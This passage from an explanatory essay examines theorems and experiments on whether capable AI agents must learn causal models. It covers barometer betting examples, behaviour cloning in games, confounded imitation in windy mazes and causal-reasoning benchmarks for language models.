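|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure forced low | Needle pinned high | 0.556 | 0.90 |
| Pressure forced high | Needle pinned low | 0.556 | 0.10 |
| No change | Needle pinned low | 0.758 | 0.34 |

Forcing the pressure changes the chance from 0.90 to 0.10, so pressure affects the needle. If the needle were the cause, the chance would be 0.34 whichever way somebody forced the pressure. We can use the last row to calculate how often the pressure is normally low. If that share is x, then 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.34, so x = 0.3. We have now recovered the whole causal model from the bets, including the arrow, which we couldn't get from a million days of records. The general proof works backwards in the same way, from the variables that directly affect the score to their causes, and then to the causes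 of those.

Theorem 2 covers agents that make mistakes. If the agent's regret is at most δ, its choices determine an approximate causal model, and for small δ the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ. In the first experiment, an agent that may lose up to 0.02 points per bet could switch anywhere between q = 0.544 and q = 0.567, so our estimate of 0.9 could range from 0.88 to 0.92. At that precision we might miss an arrow with a very weak effect. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions for any score that depends on the same variables.

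These theorems are compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem because the agent's choices under the changes already contain information about interventions. Surprisingly, one agent's choices about a single score are enough to answer every interventional question about the variables behind that score.

The theorems also don't explain how an agent could become so robust. If its training data fit both barometer models, no amount of computation can ensure that it bets correctly when somebody forces the pressure. Richens and Everitt accept this. They write that training across many environments rewards an agent for learning a causal model, but that the agent can't learn one its training data don't identify. So the theorems support the emergence claim only conditionally. If scale produces an agent this robust, the agent will have an implicit causal model, but scale can produce such an agent only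 if the training data identify that model.

The dispensability claim fares worse, although its defenders could still defend a weaker version. The theorems assume an agent that performs well under interventions on every variable in the environment, but people get by with causal beliefs that are patchy and often wrong. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would reveal a less complete causal model, but they don't prove it. Their proofs also exclude decisions that affect the environment, so they cover a doctor who ranks patients by risk but not one who treats them.

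Telling the agent what has changed makes its task easier, so an agent that isn't told needs at least the same knowledge. Telling it is therefore not another weakness, although it might look like one.

"Learned a causal model" may also be the wrong description. The theorems show that someone who knows the variables and the scoring rule can work out the causal model from the agent's choices, but not that a distinct part of the network holds it. A huge table listing the best bet for every possible change would also satisfy the theorems' conditions. This matters to anyone hoping to find and inspect the model inside the network, but less to the dispensability claim, since even the table contains all the causal information.

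### Agents that act over many steps

Richens and colleagues removed one of these restrictions in 2025 by studying agents whose actions do change the environment. The agent sees the full state of the environment and receives goals with up to n steps. Its success rate must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Imagine a lever that opens a door with some unknown probability. We let the agent choose between two goals: pull the lever 50 times and have the door open at most k times, or pull it 50 times and have the door open more than k times. If the agent starts to prefer "at most k" when k reaches 15, the probability is about 15/50, or 0.3. In general, if P is the true probability that an action leads to a given next state, the error of the estimate is at most

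√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.10 for goals of 51 steps and 0.03 for goals of 501 steps. An agent that can carry out long plans must therefore have an accurate model of what its actions do, even if the agent fails fairly often.

Richens and colleagues prove, however, that if an agent cares only about the next step, nobody can recover the probabilities from its choices, even if it chooses perfectly. The dispensability claim therefore still holds for agents that never plan ahead, though few people would call such agents generally competent.

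They also tested whether the result depends on the strict performance guarantee, by training agents on random actions in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes the formula above useless. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The 2025 theorem covers more kinds of agent, but less causal knowledge can be recovered from them. If the state records pressure and needle at the same moment, an agent can know exactly what follows each of its actions without knowing which of the two moves the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. A system that is good at new tasks could therefore still fail when its environment changes.

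*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes the conditions further, to agents that act partly at random and perform well only on average. In fully observed environments, the agent's choices still reveal approximately what each action does. They generally can't answer counterfactual questions, for the same reason that the drug trial couldn't. If the agent sees only part of its environment, it must at least remember enough to distinguish past events that call for different confident predictions. Nayebi stresses that these results depend on the tasks, because an agent need not learn a distinction that its goals never test.

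Richens and colleagues think their theorem favours designs with an explicit world model. Engineers have often avoided such designs because accurate models are hard to learn, and if a general agent has to learn one anyway, they may as well tackle the problem directly. This is sensible advice, but the theorem doesn't require it. The proof holds for any architecture and training method, so an agent designed without an explicit world model will still learn one if it becomes good enough at long tasks.

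## What experiments on trained models show

The theorems don't settle whether ordinary training produces agents with correct causal knowledge, or how much scale helps. To find out, researchers have to train networks and then test how a change affects them.

### Copying human players

The most direct test of scale comes from video games. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) collected over 8,300 hours of gameplay by skilled players across more than 40 games. They trained networks from scratch to predict a player's next key presses and mouse movements, a method called behaviour cloning.

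A network trained this way can learn the wrong cause. The standard example is a car with a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Braking usually lasts for many frames of video, so the light predicts very well whether the driver will brake in the next frame. The network may then learn to brake when it sees the light rather than when it sees an obstacle.

Yue and colleagues first studied this with small networks that received five inputs: whether an obstacle was present, whether the brake light was on from the previous step, and three random numbers. The networks learned from a driver who braked exactly when there was an obstacle. Suppose an obstacle appears once every 100 frames and stays for 10 (invented figures). A network that copies the light is wrong only on the obstacle's first frame and the first frame after it leaves, so it predicts the driver correctly 98% of the time. But if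 the same network drives, it hits every obstacle, because the light never comes on until the car brakes.

To find out which cause a network had learned, Yue and colleagues showed it each clue without the other:

c = log P(brake | obstacle, no light) − log P(brake | light, no obstacle)

A network that brakes with probability 0.9 for the obstacle alone and 0.1 for the light alone scores 2.2. One with these probabilities reversed scores −2.2, and one that always brakes for the obstacle alone and never for the light alone has an infinite score. Every network with at least one nonlinear layer came close to the right rule, and deeper networks learned it faster. A purely linear network made no progress, although it can represent the rule.

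The main experiment used four networks with between 150 million and 1.2 billion parameters, trained on between 6% and 100% of about 7,000 hours of play. At 20 frames a second, players mostly press the same keys from one frame to the next, so a network can predict well by repeating the last action and ignoring the screen. To detect this, Yue and colleagues replaced some frames with frames from another scene in the same game, left the record of past actions unchanged, and measured how much the network's predictions changed. Their measure, the KL divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. For example, if there are two possible actions and the network gives "keep running" a probability of 95%, a swap that leaves this at 95% adds nothing to the score, while one that lowers it to 50% adds 0.49.

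The score generally rose with both network size and the amount of data, except when the networks had only about 30 million frames to learn from. Prediction error changed much less. On the curve that Yue and colleagues fitted for their largest network, increasing the data from 30 million to 500 million frames lowers the error only from about 1.146 to 1.129. This fits Branwen's argument that the last small gains in prediction require understanding.

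The score has a serious limitation, though, because it measures whether a network uses the screen, not whether it uses the right part of it. A network that braked in response to a brake light in the picture would score well. The score also kept rising after networks had begun to overfit, that is, to memorize their training data and get worse on new play. The large networks don't confirm the finding about depth. From smallest to largest, they had 10, 20, 9 and 22 layers, so the second largest was the shallowest.

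Measures other than scale also helped. Yue and colleagues saw much less of the problem after they added a separate component to turn the network's output into key presses. They also used data from people who took over when a partly trained network got stuck, which made up less than 1% of the total. Neither measure is a causal model, so the study supports the design claim, at least for games in which the player can see what matters.

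### A compass that responds to the wind

Imitation turned out very differently in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026), where simulated robots learned to walk through mazes by imitating an expert. In one set of mazes, a four-legged "ant" robot had to cope with gusts of wind. The expert knew which way it was facing. The imitator didn't, but it had a compass, and the wind disturbed the compass as well as pushing the robot. An imitator might learn to turn right when the compass points east, although an eastward gust caused both the reading and the expert's turn. Tagor and colleagues then changed the wind pattern. A second set of mazes had a humanoid robot, earth tremors and a vibration sensor.

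They trained two versions of each of four imitation methods. One version used every available sensor. The other used a causal graph supplied by the researchers to work out which sensors were safe to use, and it left out the compass or the vibration sensor as a result. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the goal for two of the methods. Cloning only copies the expert's recorded actions, while IQ-Learn also practises in the simulator.

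| Maze | Expert | Cloning, all sensors | Cloning, with graph | IQ-Learn, all sensors | IQ-Learn, with graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 87.6 | 0 | 77.9 | 0 | 84.3 |
| Ant, large | 55.9 | 0 | 39.8 | 0 | 58.9 |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8 | 5.4 | 10.4 | 2.4 | 19.1 |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 0 | 3.0 |

The ant results leave little doubt. The differences in the large humanoid maze mean little, because even the expert usually failed there and the imitators had only 100 runs each. Even with the graph, GAIL, an older method, reached the goal in only 7.3% of runs in the large ant maze and never in the humanoid mazes.

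No one could have predicted the failure from the training results. As long as the wind pattern stayed the same, the versions with all the sensors did about as well as the others, and sometimes better, because the compass was a useful extra clue. Three of the four methods, including IQ-Learn, let the robot try out its own actions during training, but only in the original wind, and this practice didn't prevent the failure. Learning from actions therefore isn't a general cure for confounding, because the agent also has to experience variation in the conditions that will later change.

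These results are compatible with those of Yue and colleagues. In the braking example, the true cause is among the network's inputs, and the data include moments when there is an obstacle but no light, or a light but no obstacle. A network that relies on the obstacle instead of the light predicts the driver's actions better, so ordinary training favours the right cause. In the windy maze, the wind is hidden, and a network that ignores the compass may predict the expert's actions worse until the wind changes. More data of the same kind would then strengthen the network's reliance on the compass.

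Tagor and colleagues used small networks, didn't vary their size, and didn't train them on many different wind patterns. A large network trained on enough patterns might have learned to rely less on the compass without being given a graph. Training such a network would test the scaling proponents' view much better than either of these experiments does. Using a graph also requires someone to know it in advance, and Tagor and colleagues warn that a missing arrow can make the robot rely on the wrong sensors.

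### Learning to experiment by watching

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration that passive training can teach an agent how to find out which of two things is the cause, even when its records don't show it. They built simple artificial systems in which a few variables affected one another, with different causal links in each system. An expert first changed the variables to see what happened, then used what it had learned to reach a goal. The agents only imitated recordings of the expert. When allowed to act in new systems, they experimented, and discovered and used causal links that had never appeared in the training data.

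This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the agent learns only its strategy from the recordings and gets the facts about the new system from its own interventions. The recordings were also unusually helpful, since they showed somebody experimenting competently. Records of shoppers or hospital patients contain much less of this, though textbooks and laboratory notebooks contain a fair amount.

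In a more complicated environment, the agents needed written explanations of the expert's actions. These explanations identified the right cause, so the agents could learn even from data in which the possible causes always occurred together. Lampinen and colleagues also tested a 2022 language model trained only to predict text. It could carry out such experiments after seeing a few worked examples with explanations in its prompt. Pretraining had therefore given it some of what it needed, but it still had to run the experiments to find the answer.

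### Orbits without gravity

A model can also predict accurately without learning the underlying law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planets orbiting their stars, and it learned to predict the planets' next positions very accurately. They then trained it a little more to predict the force on each planet. This should have been easy if the network had organized its knowledge around Newton's law of gravitation, because the force depends only on the two masses and the distance between them. But its force predictions were poor. When they looked for a formula that fitted those predictions, they found a different strange formula for each sample of solar systems, and none was Newton's.

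The result is less surprising than it sounds. An undisturbed planet follows an ellipse, and a network can continue an ellipse without representing forces, just as Kepler could describe one without Newton's law. That law is needed to predict what would happen if somebody doubled the star's mass, but the training never required such a prediction. The failure is therefore evidence against the idea that a model that predicts accurately always learns the underlying causes. It is much weaker evidence against the emergence claim, which concerns varied data, because this network was trained only on orbits.

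The test shows that the network didn't use Newton's law when it had to learn a closely related task from a few examples. It doesn't prove that the network contained no trace of the law, but the failure to use it may matter more in practice, since people mostly want causal knowledge so that they can apply it to something new.

### Causal questions with misleading twins

A further difficulty with language models is that they may have read the answers during training. In *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2024) tested four models from 2023 and 2024 on causal questions written from news published after the models' training data ended. The models did markedly worse than on older question sets, and Claude 3 Opus scored below 70% on the hard version of the new questions. Chi and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly recalling causal knowledge.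 But the new questions may also have been harder, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues reduced the role of recall by stating the causal links in the question and sometimes reversing them. For example, they told the models in some prompts that high urbanization makes it easier for people to rise in society, and in others that it makes it harder. They compared the models' answers with those of 48 people in an earlier study. Answers from the 2024 models GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro fitted a consistent causal model more closely than people's did, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.88 against 0.77. The correlation for GPT-3.5, from 2022, was 0.50. When either of two causes could explain an effect, learning of one should make the other less likely, but even the better models didn't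 fully make this adjustment.

Wang, Zhu and Li (2026), in *CausalFlip*, tried to distinguish causal judgement from reliance on similar wording. They wrote pairs of questions about the same three events, such as umbrella sales, traffic jams and the monsoon season. One question asks whether higher umbrella sales will cause traffic jams during the monsoon (no), and the other asks whether the monsoon will cause both (yes). One question from each pair goes into the training set and the other into the test set, so a model that copies the answer to the most similar question it has seen will get the test question wrong. Other pairs use the same sentence patterns with the answers reversed, so a model can't infer the answer from the pattern.

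Wang and colleagues tested one small model from 2024, Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. The table shows its accuracy on 1,000 questions of each kind. In a chain, one event causes a second, which causes a third. In a collider, two events separately cause a third.

| Training | Common cause | Chain | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on these questions | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| Answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
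| Answers with written reasoning | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
| Written reasoning, gradually withdrawn | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the low scores in the first two rows to reliance on similar wording. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model that always copied the answer of the most similar training question would score close to zero. Training on answers alone seems to have had little effect in either direction.

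The written reasoning helped a great deal, but it contained causal information, such as the statement that no causal path leads from umbrella sales to traffic jams. Since the test questions concern the same events as the training questions, the model may have been reusing a causal structure supplied by its trainers. Such reuse would still be progress, because Pearl complained that ChatGPT couldn't carry what it had learned from one puzzle to the next, but it isn't evidence that the model discovered any causes.

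The model also learned the structure only weakly. When Wang and colleagues put irrelevant sentences before the reasoning in the training examples, accuracy fell by an average of 16 percentage points for the model trained on full reasoning, and by 9 points for the model whose trainers had gradually stopped grading the reasoning steps. The study covered only one model size, so it can't show whether scale would fix this.

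### Putting the causal models in the data

If language models are poor at causal reasoning, one remedy is to train them on many more causal problems. Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026), in *CauSim*, had OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, write structural causal models as small computer programs. The programs grew one variable at a time, up to ten, and the variables had meaningless four-letter names so that a model couldn't answer from general knowledge. Because the programs can be run, a computer can work out the correct answer to any question about an intervention or a counterfactual. This provides training data that real patient records can't, since they contain no counterfactual outcomes.

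They used the programs to train Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model from 2024. The model received a program and a question, tried to work out the value of every variable, and then trained on its own correct answers. It started with programs of two variables and moved up to eight. Astorga and colleagues tested it on new programs with nonsense names and on programs about medicine, which it had never trained on:

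| Model | Year | Nonsense names | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, before training | 2024 | 14.7% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, after training | 2024 | 39.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2024 | 22.5% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 25.8% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 44.7% | 60.9% |

The training more than doubled the small model's score on nonsense programs and brought it close to GPT-5.5's. Adding practice questions kept improving the results throughout the range that Astorga and colleagues tried. The improvement carried over to medical programs and to descriptions in ordinary English, but less strongly. Qwen3-4B, which is only slightly larger and had none of this training, did better than the trained model on the medical programs, so a year of general progress by its developers helped more there than the special practice did.

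The test covers only part of causal reasoning. Every question includes the complete causal model, so the language model has to calculate that model's consequences but never has to find out what causes what. A system could master these calculations and still be misled by the compass in the windy maze.

The experiment gives the design claim mixed support. The network is an ordinary language model with no component reserved for causes, so nobody literally built a causal model into it. But the training data consist of explicit causal models, in a format that Pearl and his colleagues developed, and the researchers chose the order in which the network was trained on them. The result therefore supports the narrower view that networks need no special causal machinery, but not the view that causal reasoning will come from ordinary data without anyone thinking about causality.

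Sutton's advice is harder to apply. Because the names in the programs are nonsense, the programs teach a general method of reasoning rather than facts about medicine, and more computation can produce more of them. Astorga and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B improved about as much from programs it had written itself as from programs written by GPT-5. This approach is close to what Sutton recommends. It is unclear whether the causal programs were necessary, because the comparison in the table doesn't include a model that received the same amount of practice on ordinary code.

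### Working out the rules of a new game

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests the step that CauSim leaves out. Players of its small games get no instructions and have to discover what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so trying everything at random scores very low.

The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that when the benchmark appeared in March 2026, people could solve all the games and the leading AI models scored under 1%. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that by November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. In March, a critic could reasonably have cited the benchmark as proof that large general models can't work out an unfamiliar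 environment by acting in it, but could no longer do so by November.

The result is good evidence for generic learning. GPT-6.2 Astra is a general-purpose model, and a causal graph of one game would not help in the next, so it had to work out each game's rules as it played. If Richens and colleagues are right about agents that reach goals many steps away, this kind of success requires a fairly accurate model of the effects of the agent's actions.

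Leading models also go through reinforcement learning, and the test lets the model intervene as it plays, so the result isn't evidence that pretraining is enough. The final score can't show how much each of these contributed. The gap of almost 30 points between the two setups also means the engineering around the model still mattered, although adapting a setup is very different from supplying a causal graph. Players can test a guess in these games by trying it, so the games are a poor guide to problems like the windy maze, where the cause is hidden and the conditions change only after training has ended.
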